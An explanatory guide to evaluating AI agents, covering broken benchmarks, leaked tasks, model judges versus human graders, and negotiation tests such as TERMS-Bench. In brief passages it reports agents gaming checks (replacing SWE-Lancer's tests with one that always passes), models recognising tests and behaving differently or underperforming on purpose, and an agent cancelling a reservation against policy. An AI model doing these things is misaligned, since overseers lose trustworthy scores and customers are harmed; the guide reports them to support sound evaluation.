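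The software that reads an agent's answers can also be wrong. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found an apparent gap between two models that came mostly from such errors. They had pairs of agents divide two goods in free conversation, and a program looked for the word "ACCEPT" to decide whether the agents had agreed. The program first gave a success rate of 70% for a small Llama model and 93% for a larger one. After the researchers corrected the program and ran 30 new games, the small model reached 90%. They read the three remaining failures and found that two were genuine agreements in the wrong format, which brought the figure to about 97%.

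Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, but less than five months later it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail: the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same things.

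Two experienced employees can audit a test of a few hundred refund cases. They review every case that all the agents failed and a random sample of those that all of them passed, then correct the answers they both think are wrong.

### Leaked tasks

OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems and solutions in training. It compared this to students seeing the questions and answers before an exam, who will do better than other students even if they don't memorise everything. Bean and colleagues warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that developers also gradually settle on techniques that happen to suit a widely used benchmark.

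One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues regard this as a probable sign of contamination and recommend keeping some tasks unpublished for later use.

A company's old refund disputes are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but the answers can leak in other ways. If the agent looks up a dispute from last March, the order record may show that staff paid the refund in April. The company needs to restore each record to its state on the day the complaint arrived.

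An agent may also be able to reach the answers through its tools. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes, without needing the password, and score 100% without solving anything. It is safer to keep the answers on a separate machine and grade the work after the agent has stopped.

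### Comparing a test with other tests

A test with correct answers and no leaks may still measure something other than what it claims to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less.

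Benchmarks of the same concept often didn't agree with each other more closely than benchmarks of different concepts. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared scoring format counted for about twice as much as a shared concept.

The clearest case was BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

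All of these benchmarks used single question-and-answer exchanges, so the results don't carry over directly to agents. A generally capable model also tends to do well at everything, so any two benchmarks will tend to rank models similarly. A buyer can still use the same method. If six candidate agents rank in the same order in the food company's game and in a mathematics exam, the game may be measuring little beyond general ability, although six agents are too few to be sure.

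### Agents that recognise a test

A test score is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A refund test can contain many clues that it is a test, such as a customer called Test User, an order number of 12345 or a shop with only four products.

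The effect on a score depends on how often the agent notices and how much its behaviour changes. Let r be the share of test cases that it recognises, p_test its success rate on those, and p_work its success rate when it believes the case is real. Then:

score = r × p_test + (1 − r) × p_work

Suppose an agent recognises 40% of the test cases as tests and takes extra care with them, so it handles 98% of them correctly but only 90% of the rest. It scores 93.2% overall. If it treats all its actual work as real, it will make mistakes in 10% of cases, which is higher than its test error rate of 6.8%.

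The bias can also run the other way. An agent that believes nothing is at stake may be careless in a test, or may deliberately do badly to appear less capable. (Agents have also taken real systems for simulated ones, which is dangerous for a different reason.)

The marketplace can look for the effect by preparing two versions of the same 200 disputes, one with realistic names, dates and clutter, and one with obvious signs of a test. The facts and correct decisions should be identical in both. A clear difference in the results would show that the agent responds to the signs. Equal results would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent might recognise both versions as tests. Building the realistic version from old records, with the customers' personal details replaced, gives the agent fewer clues than inventing cases from scratch.

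## Grading work that has no single right answer

An agent could handle the coffee machine dispute well by paying as soon as the photographs arrive, asking the seller to comment first, or passing the case to a member of staff. A grader should accept any of these without also passing bad work just because it is polite. The main grading methods are to compare the final state of a database or file with a correct one, to apply fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions, to ask experts, or to ask another language model.

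### Final states and fixed rules

τ-bench and its successor check the final state, which costs almost nothing per attempt. Most of the expense is in specifying the complete final state for each task, and if several outcomes would be acceptable, the designer has to list them all. The check misses anything that leaves no mark on the database, such as a rude message or a false promise.

The check may also fail to run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that τ-bench calculates a score only if a conversation ends properly, for instance when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. τ-bench graded 98% of conversations run with the Tool-Calling harness but only 51% of those run with the Generalist harness; the rest stopped at a message to the customer. Grading the missing conversations afterwards closed the gap between the two harnesses. Most of the recovered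 points came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, which is a weakness in the corrected scores. A test should count ungraded attempts separately from failed ones.

A fixed rule needs less information than a final-state check. For refunds, a program could confirm that the agent looked up the order before issuing a refund, refunded no more than the purchase price, and had a photograph on file. Writing these rules takes a few hours, and applying them takes almost no computation. But they cover only what someone thought to write down. A program can confirm that the agent opened the courier's record, but not that it understood why the neighbour's signature matters.

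### Experts

Experts can judge work that no program can. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as legal documents and spreadsheets, without telling them whether a model or a person had produced each one. Hiding the source is meant to keep experts from marking work down because a machine produced it, but the source can still show, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

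For each model, the researchers collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, and the comparisons took more than an hour on average. The experts still agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Comparing two pieces of work shows which is better, but not whether either is usable. Scoring against a rubric, as Epoch AI's staff did by hand, shows what is wrong with each piece, but anything the rubric leaves out doesn't affect the score.

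### Model judges

A model judge usually works from a rubric and returns a verdict within seconds. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. They do not consider it a full substitute for experts, and they warn that models often favour their own responses. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, for example when grading required internet access.

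Grades also depend on the judge. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies graded GDPval work, and any two of them agreed on only 72% to 77% of cases.

Judges seem to do better with narrow questions. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues split each task into short true-or-false statements, and the judge matched the consensus of human graders on 250 of 278 decisions. It was less reliable on safety, where people confirmed 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 fails. Some of ShellBench's safety failures are therefore probably the judge's mistakes, so a person should read the failures before anyone rejects an agent because of them.

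### Four graders, 2,160 conversations

The most direct comparison of these methods is Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task three times under four sets of safeguards, which gives 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 conversations. Four graders then scored all of them:

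- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with the answer key.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls, but not the answer key or the company's policy.
- A second judge was identical except that it also received the policy.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for any change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

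In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy didn't allow it, but the agent cancelled it anyway. The benchmark marked the conversation as a failure, and the rule flagged a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed the conversation because it had ended smoothly and politely.

The judge without the policy graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations.

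| | Benchmark passes | Benchmark fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

The 98.2% measures the judge's consistency, not its correctness. A grader that passed everything would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark on 53.4% of these conversations (1,153 of 2,160). The judge's agreement with the benchmark was less than three points higher.

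Cohen's kappa adjusts for this problem by measuring how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each grader kept its overall pass rate but handed out its verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The judge passed 95.6% of conversations and the benchmark passed 53.4%. By chance, both would pass 0.956 × 0.534 = 51.0% of conversations and both would fail 0.044 × 0.466 = 2.1%, so p_e is about 0.531. Then:

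κ = (0.562 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.07

For comparison, the ShellBench judge's kappa with human graders was 0.75.

The benchmark could have been wrong in some of these cases, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. They assessed whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the data or leave it alone. By their labels, the judge passed a mishandled request in an estimated 39.9% of all conversations and failed a well-handled one in 1.8%.

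Im then tried stronger judges on the same 120 conversations. The table shows how often each grader agreed with people about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. It also shows how many of 11 forbidden writes each grader passed, and how many of 55 fully correct conversations it failed.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed | Correct conversations failed |
|---|---|---|---|
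| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

(These judges read complete transcripts. In the main experiment, where long transcripts were shortened, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes.)

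Giving the weaker judges the policy made almost no difference, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model rejected most of the good work as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts cost about three cents each, ten times as much as GPT-4.1 mini's, and weren't measurably better than those of a rule that uses no model.

The rule caught every forbidden write, but Im's definition guaranteed this. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task called for no change, the agent made one, and people judged this to be wrong. The rule checks for exactly the first two conditions, so it could not have missed any. A fairer test includes all 53 conversations in which people found that the agent wrongly changed the data, wrongly left it alone, or made the wrong change. The rule caught 24 of them. In most of the rest, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but got the details or the timing wrong.

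The rule also depends on knowing whether a change is due. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for an unworn shirt, but in the coffee machine dispute, the agent's task is to decide whether a refund is due.

None of the four original graders judged policy compliance better than simply calling every conversation compliant, which would have matched people's labels 68.8% of the time. People also found this hard. The two annotators agreed on 65% of conversations at first, and on 74% after they discussed the criterion and graded again. Their kappa still fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, because both answered "compliant" more often the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance. So it is best to publish the table of counts along with kappa.

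A judge can also make mistakes because its software doesn't show it all the information it needs. Some of Im's safeguards had a model check each proposed write before it went through. These safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, which occurred in 11.1% of conversations without safeguards. In one case, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. The software showed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950.

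All the judges came from one company, and newer models may do better. The study is still a strong reason not to rely on a judge that nobody has compared with people.

### Fixing the standard and leaving the answer open

The principle behind Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, is to "fix the standard of completion, not the solution". They wrote 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products, and set the criteria for each before any agent attempted it. In one task, the agent has to recommend one to three studio flats to rent, and any flats that meet the criteria will do. Three kinds of check apply:

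- A program recalculates the monthly cost of each flat and checks it against the user's limit.
- A model opens the listing that the agent cited and checks that the rent and the available date appear there.
- A model judge scores the quality of the recommendation from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5. It also sees the results of the other two checks.

At least three people agree on the criteria for each task. The criteria include needs that the user didn't state but would reasonably expect the agent to cover. The group then tries the criteria on good and bad answers, and revises them until valid alternatives pass and known mistakes lose points.

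For the coffee machine, "the agent refunds $240" would be a poor criterion, because it rules out other reasonable ways of handling the case. The marketplace could instead have a program check that any refund is within the purchase price and follows a complete claim. A second check would compare everything the agent says about the delivery with the courier's record. For the agent's first reply, the judge could use a scale like this:

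- 5: The customer knows what to send, by what date, and what will happen next.
- 3: She knows what to send but not the deadline.
- 1: She can't tell what she is supposed to do.

Huang and colleagues tested their grader by planting 472 errors in agents' work, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. It detected 90.7% of them, while a judge with one general prompt detected 80.7%. Their grader also raised a false alarm on 11.7% of unaltered claims. On the 1-to-5 scores, its agreement with two human graders averaged a kappa of 0.63, and the two humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64.

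The pass rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, 32% of attempts reached the official pass mark of 85%. The pass rate would have been 54% with a pass mark of 75%, and 7% with a pass mark of 95%. The ranking of the agents changed much less, so a pass rate is more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether one is good enough.

Writing criteria for every task is a lot of work. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work for business reports by having experts write reusable principles once for a whole field. For 150 questions about finding suppliers, this took less than 15 working days. A model turns the relevant principles into a checklist for each question, then lists the factual claims in each report and checks them online. If a conclusion depends on a claim that fails the check, the conclusion scores zero. For example, one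 report justified a price using a wrong exchange rate and got no credit for the justification. The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the evidence score, so a report with 80% for reasoning and 50% for evidence gets 40%.

On 180 reports, JADE's scores correlated at 0.86 with those of five experts, compared with 0.67 for a simple judge. It cost about 13 cents per report instead of about one cent or less. The method transferred poorly to medicine, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with scores from doctors' own checklists. The food company could try it on supplier research, but the clinic should not rely on it.

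### A correct answer that leaves out what matters most

A tax benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) contains a good example of a serious omission. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet this requirement, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she waited too long, she could lose the tax break. The model Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Opus found it in all five.

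Surge AI chose this example itself, and it has a commercial interest in showing such failures because it sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. But the problem is real, and checking the agent's statements one by one would not reveal it, since each could be true.

A rubric can include the deadline and still give it too little weight. Surge AI passes an attempt that meets at least 95% of the criteria. If a task had 40 criteria, an answer could miss two and pass, even if one was the deadline. It is safer to mark a few criteria as essential and fail any answer that misses one. A legal benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* similarly gives no credit to work that contains a serious invented fact, even if it meets every other criterion.

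Before anyone sees an agent's answer, one can find the essential criteria by asking an expert what the client would most regret not knowing. The agent's record is also worth searching. Among four high-scoring agents in EverydayBench, 55% of the points lost for ignoring an unstated need concerned something the agent had come across but left out of the finished work or failed to make clear there.

### Choosing and checking graders

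1. **Give each criterion the simplest grader that can handle it.** A program should check amounts, dates, permissions and final states. The clinic's invented messages need no judge at all, because nurses can label each one as urgent or not in advance and a program can compare the labels.

2. **Never let a model judge alone clear a serious failure.** This covers forbidden payments and cancellations, disclosure of a secret price, missed urgent messages, and omission of an essential fact. A program should check for whatever it can detect, and a person should check the rest. A judge may raise extra alarms, but it should not be able to cancel one.

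3. **Have people grade some of the same cases.** Two people should independently grade about 200 cases chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge agrees with them 90% of the time, the margin of error is about four points. With 50 cases it would be about eight.

4. **Plant serious failures.** A random sample may contain very few, so the tester should add at least 60 of the kind that matters most. If the judge catches all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of them. If it misses any, people should keep checking for that failure themselves.

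5. **Compare the judge with simple alternatives.** The report should include the table of counts, kappa, the agreement between the two people, and the score of a grader that passes everything.

6. **Read the cases on which graders disagree.** A majority vote would hide the reason. The program may contain a bug, the judge may not have seen a key record, or the two may be measuring different things. If the people disagree with each other, they should clarify the criterion and grade again independently. If they still disagree often, no one should accept or reject an agent on the basis of that criterion.

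7. **Repeat the check after any change to the judge's model, its instructions or the information it receives.** Im's results changed greatly when one judge received a policy document, so even a small change may produce a different grader.

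## Finding the step at which a decision goes wrong

Suppose the food company's agent closes a deal with nearly every test supplier but wins only half of the available gain. It may have missed a clue, such as a hint that the supplier needs cash quickly. It may have noticed the hint but misjudged how low the supplier would go. Or it may have judged the supplier correctly and then offered too much. All three mistakes would produce the same score, but each would need a different fix.

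To tell these faults apart, a tester has to know what the supplier was hiding and how it would have responded to a different offer. Nobody can know this if another language model plays the supplier, because that model has no written rules. The other model's ability also affects the result. For example, GPT-4's success rate in the six-party game fell because a weaker model played Eventix. A supplier that follows a known program avoids both problems.

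### A seller with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, TERMS-Bench. The agent bargains with a program over a single price for up to ten rounds, as the buyer in half the negotiations and the seller in the other half. Economists call this a Bayesian game, in which each side has private information (its type) and has to estimate the other side's from what it observes.

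The program draws the counterpart's type before the negotiation starts, and the agent never sees it. The type has three parts:

- The acceptance threshold is a price here: the lowest a seller will take, or the highest a buyer will pay.
- Urgency is a number from 0 to 1.
- Stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

If a buyer values some goods at 80 and the seller's threshold is 40, a deal creates a surplus of 40. At a price of 55, the buyer gets 25 of that, or 62.5%. Both sides get nothing if the talks fail.

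A seller that rejects an offer but stays in the talks sets its next price like this:

new price = old price − λ × (old price − threshold) + random noise

The concession rate λ is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency, plus 0.10 if the seller is conciliatory or minus 0.10 if the seller is aggressive. The rate also falls if the agent has recently made large concessions, and it falls most when the seller is aggressive.

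For example, an aggressive seller might have a threshold of 40, an urgency of 0.5 and an asking price of 80. Without noise, and if the agent has conceded nothing, λ is 0.16 and the price drops by 6.4 to 73.6. A neutral seller with a threshold of about 55 would make the same move. The agent can't tell the two apart from this price alone, and the difference matters because the aggressive seller would eventually accept much less.

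The seller's messages may help. After the program sets the price, it chooses a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure). GPT-5.2 then writes a message that matches both, but it can't change the price.

Zhang and colleagues created four main kinds of counterpart by varying whether the counterpart's messages reflect its true stance or are always neutral and firm, and how strongly it reacts to the agent's recent offers. They added a fifth kind with noisy prices and weak clues, and a sixth that is usually aggressive and always applies pressure. Each agent played the same 1,800 negotiations, 600 of which had no price that both sides could accept.

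### Nearly all the deals, but not the surplus

Most of the 13 models were among the leading models in spring 2026, so current models may do better. The table shows seven of them and a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own threshold with each offer. Belief error is the average error in the agent's estimates of the threshold, urgency and stance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A serious violation usually means offering or accepting a price worse than the agent's own threshold.

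| Agent | Possible deals closed | Surplus won | Belief error | Negotiations with a serious violation | Effect of informative messages on surplus won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% | −6.3 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.3% | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% | −7.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 0.237 | 2.1% | −3.3 points |
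| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% | −6.3 points |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.1% | −5.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% | −4.2 points |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | n/a | 0% | n/a |

Every agent except the much older GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals. The simple program did too, so a high deal rate proves little. Doubao closed more deals than Claude Opus 4.6, but its share of the surplus was 17 points lower. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but came ninth on surplus.

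The average violation rates are also misleading. Qwen3.6-Plus broke its own threshold in 2.1% of all negotiations, but every violation occurred in the one-third of negotiations where no deal was possible. Its violation rate in those was about 6%.

Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't in the table, avoided every impossible deal, but it ended at most 47 of those 600 negotiations itself. In nearly all the others, the counterpart walked away, which it is programmed to be able to do from the fifth round if the agent's offer is unacceptable. Kimi K2.6 also avoided every impossible deal, and it walked away by itself about half the time. A counterpart that never leaves would be a harder test for Opus 4.7.

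The ranking changed in harder negotiations, such as those with a narrow range of acceptable prices. In the hardest of five groups, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 from second to ninth.

### Whether the agent uses the clues

The last column of the table compares negotiations in which the messages reflected the counterpart's stance with negotiations in which they were always neutral and firm. All 13 models won less surplus when the messages reflected the stance, and the loss was statistically clear for nine of them. The pricing rules were the same in both conditions, so the informative messages should have helped, or at worst made no difference.

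Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, and that pressure also impaired their decisions. When they repeated the test with descriptions and prices of real Amazon products, 8 of 11 models still did worse with informative messages, but the effect was smaller. A public reference price may have given the agents a more reliable basis for their decisions than the seller's tone.

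A buyer of agents can check this easily. The food company can run each test supplier twice with the same pricing rules, once with expressive messages and once with plain ones. If the agent pays more when the messages are expressive, its reaction to tone is costing the company money.

### Whether its beliefs are right

TERMS-Bench also has the agent report its beliefs during the negotiation, including a probability for each stance. The calibration of these probabilities can only be judged over many cases. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the things it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true.

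The Brier score measures the errors in such probabilities. For three possible stances, the version in TERMS-Bench is:

B = ½ × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²]

Each p is the probability the agent gave to a stance, and each o is 1 for the true stance and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. An agent with no information that gives each stance a probability of one third always scores 0.333.

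Suppose an agent reads a seller's messages and judges that the seller is 80% likely to be aggressive, 10% neutral and 10% conciliatory. If the seller is aggressive, the score is ½ × (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.03. If the seller is neutral, it is ½ × (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.01) = 0.73, and a conciliatory seller gives the same result. If the agent makes this judgement about 100 sellers and 50 of them are aggressive, its average score is 0.38, which is worse than the 0.33 it would get by giving the three types equal probability.

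If the agent had assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% in the same 100 cases, it would have averaged 0.31. It would still have picked the same stance in each case and been right equally often, so the difference is due entirely to overconfidence. This overconfidence could affect the agent's offers, since an agent that is 80% sure of something will take bigger risks on it.

In the published results for ten of the models, the stance scores ranged from 0.324 to 0.364. Seven were worse than the 0.333 of a blind guess, and the other three were too close to it to count as clearly better. Yet the models picked the right stance between 39% and 46% of the time, more often than the 33% expected from guessing. Their predictions therefore reflected some information about the sellers, but the models with the worst scores were probably overconfident. The leading models' overall belief error also stayed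 flat or rose during a negotiation, although every round provided more evidence.

The scores have a limitation: an agent may report one belief and act on another, a problem that also affects written reasoning.

### Whether it acts well on what it knows

Zhang and colleagues computed a reference player to separate bad beliefs from bad actions. It begins with a probability for each type the counterpart could be. After each move by the counterpart, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely that type was to make that move, then rescaling the results to add up to one. It chooses its own moves by working backwards from the last round, comparing the average gain from accepting, leaving or making each possible offer.

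The last round is the simplest to work through. A buyer values the goods at 80 and can make one more offer. The evidence so far implies a 70% chance that the seller's threshold is 40 and a 30% chance that it is 55. For simplicity, we assume the seller accepts any price at or above its threshold.

- Offering 40 gains 40 if the seller accepts, so it is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average.
- Offering 55 always succeeds and gains 25.

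The reference player offers 40. An agent that reverses the probabilities values an offer of 40 at only 12, so it offers 55 and gets 25. Giving it the correct probabilities would raise its average gain by 3. Giving it the actual threshold would add a further 7.5, for an average of 35.5, because it could offer whichever of 40 or 55 matched the threshold. If an agent has the correct threshold of 40 and still offers 55, better information can't fix the error.

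Zhang and colleagues did the same with real agents, replaying the negotiations with the correct probabilities in the prompt, and again with the counterpart's true type. The table shows how much each change reduced each agent's shortfall relative to the reference player.

| Agent | Correct probabilities | True type | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
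| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | About 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

(The shares for Claude Opus 4.7 go beyond 100% because an agent that has been told the type can beat the reference player, which has to infer it.)

GPT-4o-mini did badly even with full information about the counterpart, so a company using it should work on how the model chooses its offers. The stronger models did much better once they were told the counterpart's type, so a company using one of them may benefit from asking suppliers more questions or looking up their past deals.

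The 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model's own beliefs were already good enough, or that it couldn't make good use of a list of probabilities. Its stance score of 0.325 was hardly better than a blind guess, which makes the second explanation more plausible, although the list also covered the threshold and urgency.

The reference player is the best player only against this program. It also receives the tone and posture directly, whereas an agent has to infer them from a message, so no agent can be expected to match it fully.

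An auction is a simpler way to isolate the choice of action. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever they believe about the others. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. The item still went to the right bidder in every auction, so a test of the outcome alone would have shown no difference between the models.

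### What delay costs

An agent can also choose sensible terms but take too long to reach them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured this in a supply-chain negotiation where a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides, for 2,160 games in total.

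Ideal play here is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best possible move given the other's strategy and updates its beliefs correctly.

| | Language models | Ideal player |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

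The cost of delay comes from a discount factor, δ. With a δ of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later counts as only 90 cents. A profit agreed in round τ is therefore worth:

discounted profit = δ^(τ − 1) × profit

When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, the models took 3.39 rounds on average and won 95.2% of the surplus before discounting. The ideal player took 1.25 rounds and won all of it.

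Models: 0.952 × 0.9^2.39 ≈ 0.740

Ideal player: 1 × 0.9^0.25 ≈ 0.974

The published figures, 74.7% and 97.5%, are slightly higher because Liang and Xu discounted each negotiation separately before averaging. The overall gap, 66.2% against 96.4%, is larger because in the other settings one side had a discount factor of 0.7 or 0.4. At 0.4, a profit agreed in the third round keeps 16% of its value.

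The 66.2% therefore depends heavily on the chosen discount factors and isn't an estimate of money lost. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and few contracts lose a tenth of their value in that time. Liang and Xu treat discounting as a stress test. Discounting is more realistic when a manager has to approve each offer, because every extra round then takes a day.

An agent that takes more rounds can end up with less, even if it otherwise performs as well as a faster one. Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash both won 98.7% of the surplus before discounting for delay. After discounting, Qwen3-Max had 50.8% and Gemini had 79.3%, because Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini took 2.45.

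The opening offers may account for much of the time the negotiations took. An ideal seller opens with a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept at once and a low-demand buyer will counter, so the response reveals the level of demand. Sellers played by the models proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between 40 and 80. That is a reasonable estimate of average demand, but it suits neither kind of buyer.

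Some agents also agreed to deals that lost them money, despite instructions to reject such deals. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models from each company, 0.6% between the mid-range ones and none between the strongest. In most cases, a buyer had overestimated its revenue. The model may have miscalculated the profit, skipped the calculation or failed to follow the instruction, but a program that checks the profit before the agent signs would catch all three errors.

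### Biases in choosing between options

Some systematic errors have little to do with the counterpart's type, such as a bias towards even splits. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the more patient side should get most of the surplus. When the seller was more patient, the buyer's ideal share was about 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. When the buyer was more patient, the ideal share was about 91%, but they got 71%. When both agents have this bias, the side in the weaker position gets more than its ideal share at the other side's expense.

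Some models also tend to favour one role in a negotiation. The buyer got 91% of the surplus when two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, but 38% when two copies of GPT-5.2 did. A company that tests an agent only as a buyer would learn little about how it sells.

The order in which options arrive can also affect the decision. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which customers' agents chose between offers from businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. Those models are now old, but the bias is worth checking for, since suppliers could exploit it by replying first.

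(Being the first to make an offer is a separate matter. It made little difference in Liang and Xu's study, where buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.)

The food company can test for order bias by showing its agent the same three quotes in all six possible orders. Each quote comes first in two of them, so an agent that ignores order will choose the first-listed quote a third of the time. Suppose it does so 60% of the time. If it takes the first quote automatically in a share a of cases and judges the rest on merit, then:

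a + (1 − a)/3 = 0.60, so a = 0.40

About 40% of the agent's choices would be automatic. In that case, the harness could hold all quotes until a deadline and then show them in random order. This would remove the reward for replying first, though the agent might still pick whichever quote was at the top. Asking it to score each quote before it sees the next may help.

### Matching symptoms to causes

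| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes nearly every deal, but on poor terms | It makes bad offers even when it understands the counterpart | Tell it the counterpart's true threshold. If the terms stay poor, the problem is its choice of offers |
| Its terms improve a lot once it knows the threshold | It draws the wrong conclusions, or the evidence is too thin | Give it the correct probabilities instead. If its terms improve nearly as much, its conclusions were the problem |
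| It does worse when messages contain real clues | It overreacts to tone | Keep the pricing rules the same and make the messages neutral |
| It is often sure and often wrong | It is badly calibrated | Compare its Brier score with a blind guess, and check how often its 80% predictions come true |
| It never makes an impossible deal, but rarely walks away | The counterpart ends the talks for it | Use a counterpart that never leaves |
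| It reaches good terms slowly | Its opening offers reveal little about the counterpart | Compare its opening offers and number of rounds with an ideal player's |
| It accepts deals that lose money | It miscalculates, or ignores the rule | Show it the correct profit before it decides. If it still accepts, it is ignoring the rule |
| It does well as a buyer and badly as a seller | It favours one role | Swap the roles and keep everything else the same |
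| It usually picks the first offer | It is biased by order | Show it the same offers in every possible order |

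## Judging whether written reasoning explains a choice

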